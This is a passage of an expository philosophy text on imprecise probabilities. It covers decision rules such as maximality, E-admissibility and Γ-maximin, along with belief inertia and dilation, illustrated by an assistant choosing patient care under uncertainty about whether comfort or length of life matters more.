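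Levi objected that maximality takes no account of how good a compromise is. He illustrated this with two versions of a betting problem in which the probability of an event could be anything from 0 to 1. In the first version, one gamble wins $55 if the event occurs and loses $45 if it doesn't, another wins $55 if the event doesn't occur and loses $45 if it does, and the compromise is to decline both and get nothing. In the second version, the gambles win $45 and lose $55. The expected values of the two gambles average $5 at every probability in the first version, so at least one gamble is always better than declining. In the second version they average −$5, and declining is best when the probability is close to 0.5. E-admissibility therefore permits declining only in the second version. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because no option has a higher expected value than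 another at every probability.

On Levi's view, an assistant that chooses C picks an option that is not best under any distribution it takes seriously. He compared this to judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

Defenders of maximality can point out that his own rule, E-admissibility, violates a consistency condition that maximality satisfies. The condition, Sen's property γ, requires that an option permitted from each of several menus also be permitted when the menus are combined. E-admissibility permits the assistant to choose C when the only alternative is A, and when the only alternative is B, but not when all three are available.

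Levi accepted the violation, because someone whose credence is indeterminate need not use the same distribution for every choice. That defence doesn't work for an assistant that has a precise credence but can't identify it.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the assistant could toss a fair coin and provide home care if it landed heads and hospital treatment if it landed tails. The toss has an expected score of 5 under both V1 and V2, so it is worth 5 at every p, one point more than C. A biased coin also beats C on every distribution in the set if its chance of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4.

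Once the toss is on the menu, all five rules reject C. The toss has a lower expectation of 5 and a maximum regret of 2, so Γ-maximin and minimax regret both choose it. Even interval dominance now excludes C, because C's upper expectation is only 4.

This is an instance of a general result proved in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi. If an option is not best on any distribution in a closed, convex set, then some mixture of the options that are best on at least one distribution beats it on all of them. A closed set includes its boundary, as the range from 0.3 to 0.7 does, and a convex set includes every weighted average of its members. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the same options once every mixture is available, a theorem that Schervish and colleagues credit to Walley.

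The theorem can fail for a set that isn't closed. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three gambles. One of them ties for best under a single distribution on the edge of the set and is worse under every other distribution. E-admissibility permits that gamble only if the set includes that distribution. Maximality permits it either way, even when all mixtures of the gambles are available.

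Levi thought that menus containing every mixture were the exception. If people could always choose a mixture, he pointed out, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. If the assistant cannot toss a coin, the argument shows only that C would lose to a mixture the assistant can't choose.

A toss may also be unacceptable in a moral decision. Its score of 5 depends on assuming, under both hypotheses, that a gamble is worth the average of its possible scores and that it doesn't matter how the assistant reaches its decision. But a view about what is good for the patient might also imply that leaving her care to chance would wrong her. If the fair toss lost more than a point for this under both hypotheses, C would beat it. The toss might instead gain points for giving the daughter's view and the son's view an equal chance. The assistant therefore has to score the toss directly under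 each hypothesis, instead of calculating its score from those of A and B.

Once the coin has landed heads, the assistant has to provide home care, which is worth less than C whenever p is below 0.4. The toss gives no evidence about whether comfort or length of life matters, so an assistant that follows Γ-maximin would now prefer C to home care. It can therefore benefit from the toss only if it can bind itself to the result.

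In ordinary betting, where tossing a coin has no downside, the toss is a strong reason to reject C. When choosing the patient's care, the case against C depends more on Levi's other argument, that no credence in the set makes C the best choice.

### A better compromise, and whether the set must be convex

The result changes if we replace C with F, the better mixture, which scores 6 under both hypotheses. F is not the best option under either hypothesis, but it has the highest expected value when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so A, B and F are all E-admissible. The fair toss is still worth only 5, so it beats C but not F.

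If the set contained only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, as with the two-member committee, E-admissibility would exclude F. Each of the other four rules gives the same result on this menu for both sets. A decision-maker who uses E-admissibility therefore has to decide whether the set should be convex.

Levi required the set to be convex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces this to his view that a set represents an unresolved conflict. Someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any potential resolution, and Levi thought every weighted average of the two was a potential resolution. He cited theorems that support averaging when the conflict is between utility functions, but his argument for averaging probabilities is less clear.

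The main objection is that averaging can destroy agreement about independence. The two doctors in the earlier example agreed that two complications were independent, but the average of their probabilities made one complication evidence for the other. Seidenfeld and colleagues developed a theory of choice that does not require convexity. It coincides with Levi's E-admissibility when the probabilities and the utilities each form a convex set and every pairing of a probability with a utility is allowed.

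In the care example, p is the only uncertain quantity, so averaging cannot destroy independence between quantities. Leaving out the middle of the range would also have the odd result that the assistant could choose home care, which scores 0 if V2 is true, but not F, which scores 6 whichever hypothesis is true.

The objection becomes serious if the assistant is also unsure whether a treatment will work. Suppose one adviser gives V1 and success a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both say that success has no bearing on V1. Under the average of their distributions, seeing the treatment succeed would raise the probability of V1 from 1/2 to 5/9, so success would count as evidence for V1 even though both advisers say it isn't. The assistant can avoid this by letting its credence in V1 take any value from 1/3 to 2/3 while keeping V1 independent of success in every distribution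 in its set. That set isn't convex, but it still contains the middle credences that make F permissible.

### Ellsberg's urn and caution

Γ-maximin is the most cautious of the five rules. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, illustrates this kind of caution. Each bet below pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

| Bet | Probability of winning | Lower expectation |
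|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

Γ-maximin requires the common preferences for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because in each pair it favours the bet whose probability is known. Maximality and E-admissibility allow either bet in each pair, so they permit the pattern without explaining why people show it. Minimax regret ranks the two bets in each pair equally, because each bet could fall short of the other by at most 1/3. In the first pair, red falls short by that much if there are no yellow balls, and black does if there are no black ones.

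The pattern has appeared in many experiments, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some that suggest it is less common than people usually assume. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein doubt that it is a response to unknown probabilities. In everyday life, a person who offers you a bet may have an advantage, so it is sensible to suspect that the odds are against you. Someone with precise probabilities who suspects this could choose as Ellsberg's subjects do. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, the urn experiments give little support to caution about value, since no opponent has an advantage over you when the question is whether comfort or length of life matters more.

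Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that economists have not shown Ellsberg's pattern to be a rational response to unknown probabilities. He proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness instead of avoiding unknown probabilities. Whether a choice is robust depends on the other options available, so he thinks such a person may legitimately violate some of the usual consistency conditions.

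Γ-maximin also violates the *independence* axiom of standard decision theory, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of them is better. Under Γ-maximin, a mixture can be worth more than any of the options in it. Home care and the hospital each have a lower expectation of 3, and C beats both, but a fair toss between home care and the hospital has a lower expectation of 5 and beats C. By contrast, if E-admissibility rejects two options, it also rejects every mixture of them.

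How cautious Γ-maximin is depends on the width of the set. Every distribution with p between 0.3 and 0.7 is a blend of 60% of the distribution at p = 0.5 and 40% of some other distribution. A general result that Jansen and colleagues report then implies that the rule scores each option as

0.6 × (its expected value at p = 0.5) + 0.4 × (its worst score)

For home care this is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0, or 3. The assistant therefore acts like someone who has a credence of exactly 0.5 but trusts it only 60%, and gives the other 40% of the weight to the worst case. J. L. Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed this scoring rule in 1952 for people who doubt their own probabilities.

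Such caution can mean giving up a large possible gain to avoid a slightly lower minimum. An option worth 3.1 on every distribution would beat home care, which is worth anything from 3 to 7. Bradley describes a more moderate rule, based on one by Leonid Hurwicz, that takes a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations. In the care example, C is the best choice only if the lower expectation gets at least three-quarters of the weight.

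Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested another way to moderate Γ-maximin. They would rank the distributions by reliability, discard those below some threshold, and apply Γ-maximin to the rest. If only values of p between 0.45 and 0.55 were reliable enough, home care and the hospital would both beat C. In their tennis example, someone who knows that the players are evenly matched can rely on a probability near 1/2 of either player winning, but someone who has never heard of the players has no basis for preferring one probability to another. An assistant facing unresolvable value uncertainty is like the second person. It cannot decide which distributions to discard from evidence alone, because no observation favours one ratio of V1 to V2 over another.

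### Tests for comparing the rules

One test is whether a rule can lead someone into a *Dutch book*, a collection of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues prove that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all pass. They call a bet favourable if the rule requires taking it over not betting. A favourable bet cannot have a negative expected value under any distribution in the set, so neither can a collection of such bets. A Dutch book would have a negative expected value under every distribution, so favourable bets cannot form one.

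Teddy Seidenfeld has argued for E-admissibility over Γ-maximin on other grounds. One is that Γ-maximin violates independence, which leads to incoherent plans when a person makes several choices in a row. (Γ-maximin can also make someone unwilling to receive free information. Later sections discuss both problems.) Another is that Γ-maximin can miss a clear advantage. Suppose the assistant's p could be anything above 0.4 and up to 0.7. Home care would then be worth more than C on every distribution in the set. But its expected value could be arbitrarily close to 4, so its lower expectation would be 4, the same as C's, and Γ-maximin would treat the two as equal.

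The example depends on a single boundary point, so it matters more for the theory than for the patient. The failure of independence is more serious because it remains even when the set includes its boundary.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. Interval dominance permits five of the bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three, while Γ-maximin chooses one. The first three results are nested, as in the care example, because every E-admissible option is maximal and every maximal option survives interval dominance. With a closed set of probabilities, Γ-maximin also chooses only maximal options, but they need not be E-admissible. Here it chooses a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, although choosing randomly between two of the other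 bets in the right proportions would give an expected payoff of 2.4 either way.

The rules also respond differently when beliefs become more definite. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, narrowing the credal set can remove acceptable options but never add any. Under Γ-maximin, narrowing the assistant's set from [0.3, 0.7] to [0.45, 0.55] changes the acceptable options from C to A and B. Troffaes thinks Γ-maximin suits people who want only the most pessimistic solution.

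Computing time may also matter when there are many options. With 100 options, interval dominance requires 200 expectations, a lower and an upper one for each option, while maximality requires 9,900, one for each ordered pair. E-admissibility requires 100 somewhat larger calculations, each of which searches for a distribution that makes one option best. Interval dominance is a useful, quick first step because it never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep.

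Axioms describe the choice between maximality and E-admissibility more exactly. Both rules satisfy some common conditions. For example, adding the same amount to every option's payoff does not change which options are permissible. Given these conditions, each rule is characterised by one further axiom of its own.

- *Binariness* characterises maximality. An option is permissible exactly when it would be permissible in a choice against each of its rivals alone.
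- *Mixing* characterises E-admissibility. If an option would be impermissible with mixtures of its rivals on the menu, it is already impermissible without them.

The axioms conflict over C. It is permissible against A alone and against B alone, so binariness requires the assistant to keep it. But a toss between A and B would beat it, so mixing requires the assistant to reject it, even if no toss is available. A rule that satisfies both axioms on every finite menu has to maximise expected value on a single distribution, so anyone who uses a larger set must give up one of the axioms.

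Mixing, which treats a coin toss between options as a further option, is easy to accept for bets, where adding the toss does no harm. It is less clearly acceptable for moral options, since someone who objects to deciding a patient's care by coin toss may also deny that an imaginary toss is a reason to reject C. That person could still accept E-admissibility for Levi's reason, that a permissible choice must be best on some distribution, but this is close to restating the rule.

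### Choosing among the options that remain

E-admissibility leaves the assistant with home care and the hospital. Levi used a second stage of tests to choose between the remaining options, such as *security*, which favours the option with the best worst case.

A and B tie on security, because each has a worst score of 0 and a lower expectation of 3. The assistant could then consider something else, such as cost, or simply pick one.

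If F replaces C on the menu, security does decide the choice. A, B and F all pass the first stage, and F has by far the best worst case, so Levi's assistant chooses the same compromise as an assistant that follows Γ-maximin. The two assistants choose differently when the compromise is poor. On the original menu, C has the best security but fails the first stage, so Levi's assistant rejects it.

Another possible test is how much of the credal set supports each option. Jansen and colleagues propose measures of this for E-admissible options. F is best on half of the range from 0.3 to 0.7, while A and B are each best on a quarter, so this test would also favour F. But a larger share of the range seems to count in an option's favour only if the values of p in the range are about equally probable. Under that assumption, the assistant would have an overall credence of 0.5 and could have used that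 number from the start.

Second-stage tests can also make an option permissible only because another option was added to the menu. Suppose the hospital is full, so the assistant has to choose between A and C. Both are E-admissible, and security favours C. If a hospital bed then becomes free, C drops out at the first stage and the assistant may choose home care (A) or the hospital (B). E-admissibility alone never does this, because an option it permits stays permissible when other options are removed.

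Minimax regret switches in the opposite direction. When choosing between A and C, it selects A, because A's maximum regret is 1 and C's is 3. When the bed becomes free, A's maximum regret rises to 4 and the rule selects C. Γ-maximin chooses C both times, because an option's lower expectation does not depend on what else is available. Nehring's account allows for changes like these, but the assistant might have difficulty explaining to the patient's family why its recommendation changed when a bed they did not want became free.

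## How a set learns, and when it cannot

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' theorem to each distribution in it, discarding any that gave the new evidence a probability of zero. The updated distributions form the new set.

Suppose the assistant's credence that comfort is what matters (V1) runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and it consults a rater who knows the patient well and identifies the true hypothesis 80% of the time, whichever it is. The rater says comfort. That answer is four times as likely under V1 as under V2, so it multiplies the odds on V1 by 4 in every distribution in the set. The lowest odds rise from 3/7 to 12/7 and the highest from 7/3 to 28/3, so the credence now runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. Home care (A) now has the highest expected value throughout that range, so maximality, which previously permitted A, B and C, permits only A.

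If an equally reliable second rater then says length of life, the odds fall by the same factor and the range returns to 0.3 to 0.7. If two more raters say comfort instead, it becomes about 0.96 to 0.99. The highest odds in the set are still about 5.4 times the lowest, as they were at the start, but near certainty that difference hardly affects the probabilities. (Some evidence widens a range instead, an effect called dilation.)

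### A vacuous set stays vacuous

An assistant that starts with a vacuous set learns nothing from the same rater. The distributions that give V1 a probability of 0 or 1 stay where they are, because updating by Bayes' theorem can't change those probabilities. The others all move towards V1. For example, the distribution that started at 0.2 is now at 0.5, and the one that started at about 0.1 is now at 0.3. But together the distributions still cover every value from 0 to 1, so the range hasn't narrowed.

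Philosophers call this *belief inertia*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem back at least to a 1980 book by Levi. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. Someone who starts with a vacuous credence in the first hypothesis could draw four billion green marbles, replacing each one, and still have a vacuous credence. Removing only 0 and 1 from the set makes no difference, because the remaining values still fill the whole range between them after every draw.

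Conclusive evidence is an exception. If something happened that was impossible under V2, the distribution certain of V2 would drop out and all the others would move to 1.

Evidence that does not distinguish the hypotheses, such as the answer of a rater who is right only half the time, also leaves the credences in any set unchanged.

| Credence in V1 before the rater says comfort | If the rater is right 80% of the time | If the rater is right 50% of the time |
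|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Value uncertainty is unresolvable only if all the available evidence is like the 50% rater's answer, in which case no choice of prior would help. The 80% rater's answer is useful evidence, but the vacuous assistant cannot use it because of its starting set of priors.

### Inertia without a vacuous set

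It may seem that the assistant could avoid inertia by excluding extreme credences. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, shows that this isn't always enough.

Suppose the assistant interviews patients with the same illness to estimate what share of them would choose comfort. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a family of priors for problems of this kind. Each has a starting credence γ that the next person will choose comfort, and a stubbornness λ. After n interviews in which h people choose comfort, the credence that the next person will do so is

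(λγ + h) / (λ + n)

The prior therefore works like λ imaginary interviews in which a share γ of the people chose comfort. Suppose γ is 0.7 and 500 of 1,000 real patients choose comfort. The credence then falls to about 0.50 if λ is 10 and to 0.6 if λ is 1,000, but it stays above 0.699 if λ is a million.

The philosopher James Joyce suggested limiting the starting credences to an interval such as 0.3 to 0.7, and requiring every prior to give some probability to every range of possible shares. Vallinder proves that inertia occurs even with both restrictions. Whatever the interviews show, the range of credences afterwards still includes every value inside the starting interval. Each prior would approach the true share eventually, but at every stage there are others that have barely moved.

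The set from 0.3 to 0.7 learned from the 80% rater because all its priors assigned the rater the same reliability. In the interviews, the priors differ in how much weight they give each answer.

Vallinder's broader argument is aimed at philosophers who, like Joyce, use sets to avoid going beyond their evidence. On their view, a person's set should contain every credence function compatible with the evidence. Before having any evidence, a person may know that if the chance of rain is 60%, their credence in rain should be 0.6. But they have no basis for saying how probable each chance is, so their credence in rain is vacuous. They could narrow it by learning the chance from a physical theory or trusting a forecaster, but they would first need some confidence in the theory or the forecaster, and those credences are vacuous too. Vallinder concludes that their credence in any claim will stay vacuous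 unless the evidence logically settles it.

If that is right, an assistant that keeps a vacuous credence in V1, on the grounds that no evidence rules out any number, should do the same for the claim that painkillers work. This is a serious problem for the idea that evidence alone should determine the set, though not for sets chosen in some other way, as Vallinder acknowledges. Standard Bayesian theory allows someone with a single credence to start with a very stubborn prior, but Joyce's view requires the set to include such priors.

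### Accepting inertia or preventing it

Walley accepted that vacuous priors lead to vacuous conclusions. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state of uncertainty, so a trivial model was appropriate for it. For practical work, he recommended priors that are close to vacuous but not completely so. Joyce also accepts inertia when a person knows nothing about a coin, because that person has no settled view about how earlier tosses should change their mind. These replies are reasonable for isolated cases, but they would be hard to accept if inertia were as widespread as Vallinder argues.

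Rinard argues that a vacuous credence is never rational. Suppose one urn contains only green marbles and you know nothing about the colours in another. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second, so no distribution in your set should assign probability 1 to drawing green from the second. To rule out probabilities just below 1, Rinard replaces the first urn with one that has a single white marble in a million. You should still be more confident of drawing green from it than from the second.

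The same reasoning could limit the assistant's credences. It should surely be more confident that at least one of twenty tosses of a fair coin will land tails than it is in either view, that comfort is what matters or that length of life is. Its credence in V1 would then have to lie between about 0.000001 and 0.999999. That range is still extremely wide, but ten independent 80% raters who all said comfort would raise its lower end to 0.5, and an eleventh would raise it to 0.8. Even very weak limits therefore allow learning when the reliability of the evidence is known.

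Limits on stubbornness can help when the force of the evidence is uncertain. Bradley proposes a maximum value for λ and no limit on γ. After n interviews in which h people choose comfort, the credence that the next person will do so then runs from

h / (n + λmax) to (h + λmax) / (n + λmax)

If each prior has the weight of at most 10 interviews, and 500 of 1,000 people interviewed choose comfort, the credence that the next person will choose comfort ranges from about 0.495 to 0.505. Statisticians call this the imprecise Dirichlet model. Before the first interview, it allows any credence strictly between 0 and 1, but the range narrows as interviews accumulate.

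This remedy works if the interviews reveal without error what people value. But *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that models of this kind can fail to learn about quantities that people observe only through fallible signals, such as a patient's health seen through a medical test. This can happen even if errors are very rare, because some priors in the set are almost certain from the start. Under a prior on which hardly anyone values comfort, every "comfort" answer can count as a mistake. Since nobody observes another person's values directly, the assistant would probably have to limit γ as well as λ.

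Another response is to change the updating rule. Work by Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo has inspired proposals to discard priors that predicted the evidence badly. The simplest version, which Vallinder discusses, keeps a prior only if it gave the evidence a probability above some threshold. Suppose the assistant starts with a vacuous set. A prior that gives V1 probability p gives a probability of 0.2 + 0.6p that the 80% rater will say comfort, so a threshold of 0.3 removes every prior with p at or below 1/6. Updating the remaining priors raises the lower end of the range for V1 to about 0.44, which is enough to rule out C, the mixture of care.

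Vallinder points out that under this rule the order of the evidence can affect the result, and that the rule may discard every distribution. Both problems arise if one rater says comfort and another says length of life. If the assistant hears "comfort" first, its final range is about 0.17 to 0.56, but if it hears "length of life" first, the range is about 0.44 to 0.83. If it hears both at once, the rule discards every distribution, because each gave that pair of answers a probability of only 0.16. The rule also can't narrow the set when the evidence doesn't distinguish V1 from V2, because every distribution then predicts the evidence equally well.

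In *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, Elkin (2017) proposes starting with the vacuous prior and replacing it with whatever probabilities the new evidence makes plausible. This works when someone learns that a coin is fair and adopts a credence of 0.5. But Elkin has no general rule for choosing the replacement, and the assistant can make no observation that reveals the chance that comfort is what matters.

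### Where the bounds come from

A set that can learn usually needs limits, and those limits can determine the choice. Maximality permits C when the range is 0.3 to 0.7 but not when it is 0.41 to 0.59, because home care and the hospital (B) are then each worth at least 4.1 across the whole range. Narrowing the range slightly, from 0.39–0.61 to 0.41–0.59, is enough to make both maximality and Γ-maximin go from permitting C to rejecting it.

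This looks like the arbitrary precision the set was meant to avoid. An assistant that cannot justify a credence of exactly 0.5 may have no better justification for a lower bound of 0.41 rather than 0.39. Good evidence soon makes the difference irrelevant. After one 80% rater says comfort, those bounds become about 0.74 and 0.72, and maximality permits only home care in both cases. But if no evidence distinguishes V1 from V2, the original bounds never change.

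*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* argues that bounds are unacceptable to anyone who thinks evidence alone should determine belief, because two people with the same evidence could choose different ones. Bounds can also commit a person to strong opinions about other claims. If someone's credence that an unfamiliar coin will land heads can never exceed 0.99, whatever the earlier tosses showed, they must give a run of 1,000 heads a probability below 0.0001, even with no evidence against it. The paper instead recommends Henry Kyburg's theory, in which probabilities are objective logical relations between evidence and claims.

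Rinard agrees that any exact endpoints would be falsely precise, and compares the problem to looking for the first shade in a spectrum that is not definitely red. Giving each distribution a degree of membership in the set doesn't solve the problem, because there would still be an exact point at which the degree rose above zero. Her solution is to interpret an interval from 0.00001 to 0.99999 as meaning only that every number outside it is definitely not the person's credence. The interval may also contain numbers that are definitely not the person's credence, so a slightly narrower one could be accurate too.

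This reading works well with maximality, because narrowing an interval never restores an option the rule has rejected. The assistant can therefore reject the poorer form of home care (D) without knowing the exact endpoints of its credence interval. The drawback is that it may have no definite answer about whether C is permissible, since a narrower interval might rule C out. Under Γ-maximin, even its first choice would be uncertain.

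Bradley defends his cap on stubbornness as an expression of a person's attitude to epistemic risk. Someone keen to draw conclusions early will choose a low cap, and someone more afraid of error will choose a high one. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart had argued that anyone who wants objective credences must include every prior that fits their evidence, however stubborn. Bradley replies that rationality could also require that a certain amount of evidence raise the lower probability above zero, by an amount that depends on the person's attitude to risk. This is a plausible defence of a learning speed, but it gives less support to the bounds on V1 when there is nothing to learn, because no choice of bounds would then lead to a conclusion sooner.

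Vallinder suggests admitting that the choice of a set is partly subjective. Any credence that allows learning goes beyond the evidence, but a set can go beyond it by less than a single number does. He also considers it promising to attach weights to the distributions, or degrees of confidence to the ranges. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a person could then be more confident that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, even if their set still included both possibilities. But weights that depend on evidence would not change the balance between V1 and V2 if no evidence distinguished them.

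The case for bounds is weaker if the assistant is sure that no evidence could ever distinguish V1 from V2. The ratio between their probabilities would then never change under a single credence or a bounded set either, so inertia is no reason to avoid leaving the ratio completely open. The assistant could still learn about other hypotheses. Suppose every distribution in the set gives a probability of 0.5 to V3, the hypothesis that independence is what matters, and the distributions divide the rest between V1 and V2 in every possible way. Evidence five times as likely under V1 and V2 as under V3 would reduce the probability of V3 to 1/6 in every distribution. But the assistant may be wrong about what evidence is possible. If it left the ratio completely open and a reliable rater did turn up, it would learn nothing from her about whether comfort matters more than length of life.

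## Dilation: when an answer makes a credence less precise

An answer to a question can widen the range of credences in a claim, and for some questions every possible answer would do so. This is called *dilation*. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information is worth having, and Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld later reported an example of dilation to him. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study in 1993.

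### The definition, and the role of dependence

Suppose an enquiry has several possible answers, exactly one of which will turn out to be true, and every distribution in the credal set gives each answer some probability. The enquiry dilates a claim E if, for every answer H,

lowest P(E | H) < lowest P(E) ≤ highest P(E) < highest P(E | H)

where "lowest" and "highest" refer to the distributions in the set. The old range lies strictly inside the new one whatever the answer is. Seidenfeld and Wasserman called this strict dilation, and also studied weaker versions in which one end of the range may stay where it was.

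Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* gives an example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first, and you have no idea how. Your credence in heads is exactly 0.5 for each toss. The probability that both tosses land heads could be anything from 0, if the second toss always lands opposite to the first, to 0.5, if it always matches. You then see the second toss land heads. To get the probability that the first toss also landed heads, you divide the probability of two heads by 0.5, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. Seeing tails would have had the same effect.

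Two claims are independent under a distribution if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are positively correlated if learning one raises the probability of the other, and negatively correlated if it lowers it. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved three results that connect dilation with correlation:

- If an enquiry dilates E, then for each answer H, any distribution that gives E its lowest probability after H makes E and H negatively correlated. Any distribution that gives E its highest probability after H makes them positively correlated.
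- If the set is also closed and convex, then for each answer H it contains a distribution under which E and H are independent.
- Dilation is certain if, for each answer H, two kinds of distribution exist in the set. One gives E its lowest initial probability and makes E and H negatively correlated, and the other gives E its highest initial probability and makes them positively correlated.

So an enquiry cannot dilate the credence in a claim that is independent of every answer under every distribution in the set. In Walley's example, learning that the second toss landed heads raises the probability that the first did too under the distributions on which the tosses tend to match, and lowers it under those on which they tend to differ.

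### White's painted coin

Philosophers took up dilation after Roger White published a puzzle about it in 2010. In the puzzle, you know nothing about whether some statement S is true, so your credence in it is vacuous. A friend who knows whether S is true takes a fair coin and paints over both sides. Of "S" and "not S", she writes the true one on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses the coin in front of you and it lands with "S" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

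Take any distribution in your set and let p be the probability it gives to S.

1. The "S" side lands up if S is true and the coin lands heads, or if S is false and the coin lands tails. The coin is fair and its landing does not depend on S, so this has probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2.
2. The probability that the coin lands heads *and* shows "S" is p/2.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives P(heads | "S" up) = p. By the same reasoning, P(heads | "not S" up) = 1 − p.

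In your set, p takes every value from 0 to 1, so whichever side lands up, your credence in heads goes from exactly 0.5 to that whole range. Your credence in S stays the same, because P(S | "S" up) is also p. Once you see "S", you know that S is true if and only if the coin landed heads. Every distribution in your set must then give heads and S the same probability, so your credence in heads becomes as imprecise as your credence in S.

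White thinks it is absurd for your credence in heads to change. If you know nothing about S, seeing "S" on the upper side of a fair coin seems to give you no evidence about whether that side is heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the upper side is irrelevant to heads only if the probability of S is exactly 1/2. Someone certain of S would take "S" as proof of heads, and someone certain that S is false would take it as proof of tails. A vacuous credence in S includes both of these extremes and every probability in between.

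### A rater who may be unreliable

The same thing can happen when an assistant asks about values. Here is an illustration. The assistant's credence that comfort is what matters (V1) runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and it asks a rater whether V1 or V2 is true. If the rater is reliable on this question (call this claim R), she gives the true answer. Otherwise she gives the opposite one. The probability of R is r, whichever hypothesis is true. For a distribution that gives V1 probability p,

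P(V1 | "comfort") = P(R | "comfort") = rp / (rp + (1 − r)(1 − p))

The two probabilities are equal because, once the rater has said "comfort", she is reliable exactly if V1 is true. If she says "length of life", she is reliable exactly if V2 is true, so

P(R | "length of life") = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p)

and the probability of V1 is 1 minus this. Putting 0.3 and 0.7 into the formulas gives the ends of each range.

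| Rater | Stage | Credence in V1 | Credence in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | Before the answer | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| | After "comfort" | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| | After "length of life" | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| r = 0.8 | Before the answer | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.8 |
| | After "comfort" | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| | After "length of life" | 0.10 to 0.37 | 0.63 to 0.90 |

These are the 50% and 80% raters described earlier, so the credence in V1 changes as before. But for both raters, either answer dilates the assistant's credence in the rater's reliability. The case of the 50% rater has the same structure as White's coin example.

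In the formulas, "comfort" multiplies the odds on R by p/(1 − p), and "length of life" multiplies them by (1 − p)/p. If p is above 1/2, "comfort" therefore raises the probability of R and "length of life" lowers it. If p is below 1/2, the effects are reversed. Dilation occurs only if the set contains distributions of both kinds. If the assistant's credence in V1 ran from 0.6 to 0.8, the first rater's answer would take its credence in R from 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.8, or to between 0.2 and 0.4. Either range is less precise than 0.5, but the answer has clearly raised or lowered the credence. This is much less puzzling than dilation, since the assistant already leaned towards comfort and has heard the rater agree or disagree.

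The choice between home care and the hospital depends on V1, not on R, so the first rater's answer does not change which options are permissible. It does affect decisions that depend on whether she was right, and a cautious assistant facing such a decision might even accept a loss to avoid hearing her answer.

### Is the answer irrelevant?

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most alarming examples of dilation rest on an ambiguity in the word "independent". Under a single distribution, two claims are independent exactly when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a set of distributions, evidence can leave the range of credences in a claim unchanged even though it changes the claim's probability under some distributions in the set.

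Suppose the credence that a treatment will work ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 both before and after a fair coin is tossed, however it lands. One distribution in the set might still move from 0.5 to 0.7 on heads or 0.3 on tails, while another does the reverse. The toss does not dilate the credence in the treatment, because the range stays the same. But learning whether the treatment worked would dilate the credence in heads from 0.5 to a range of 0.3 to 0.7. If the toss and the treatment's success are independent under every distribution in the set, learning one cannot dilate the credence in the other.

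In White's puzzle, landing heads and landing "S" side up are independent only when p is 1/2. The dependence is easy to miss because whether S is true is independent, under every distribution, both of whether the coin lands heads and of whether it lands "S" side up. Pedersen and Wheeler conclude that such examples involve either a mistake in reasoning about sets or a badly constructed set, and so give no reason to reject imprecise probabilities.

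This answers the objection that dilation makes people respond to irrelevant evidence. White could give up that description of dilation but still ask why complete ignorance about S should override the knowledge that the coin is fair.

Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggested in 2015 that the strangeness comes from the type of evidence. In White's case you learn a biconditional, that S is true if and only if the coin landed heads, and people have poor intuitions about such evidence even when all their credences are precise. Suppose the assistant has a credence of exactly 0.9 in V1 and 0.5 in the rater's reliability. When the rater says "comfort", the assistant's credence in V1 stays at 0.9 and its credence in her reliability rises to 0.9. This rise is correct, because she said what the assistant already thought was probably true, though it may seem odd that her answer changes its credence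 in her reliability so much without changing its credence in V1.

This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the answer should make no difference, but it explains less about the loss of precision. An assistant with precise credences ends up with a definite opinion of the rater, at 0.9 or 0.1, while the one with a set knows beforehand that it will not. Dilation also does not require a biconditional, since in Walley's example you learn only that the second toss landed heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore leaves open whether Hart and Titelbaum's explanation covers every case.

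### The argument from future credences

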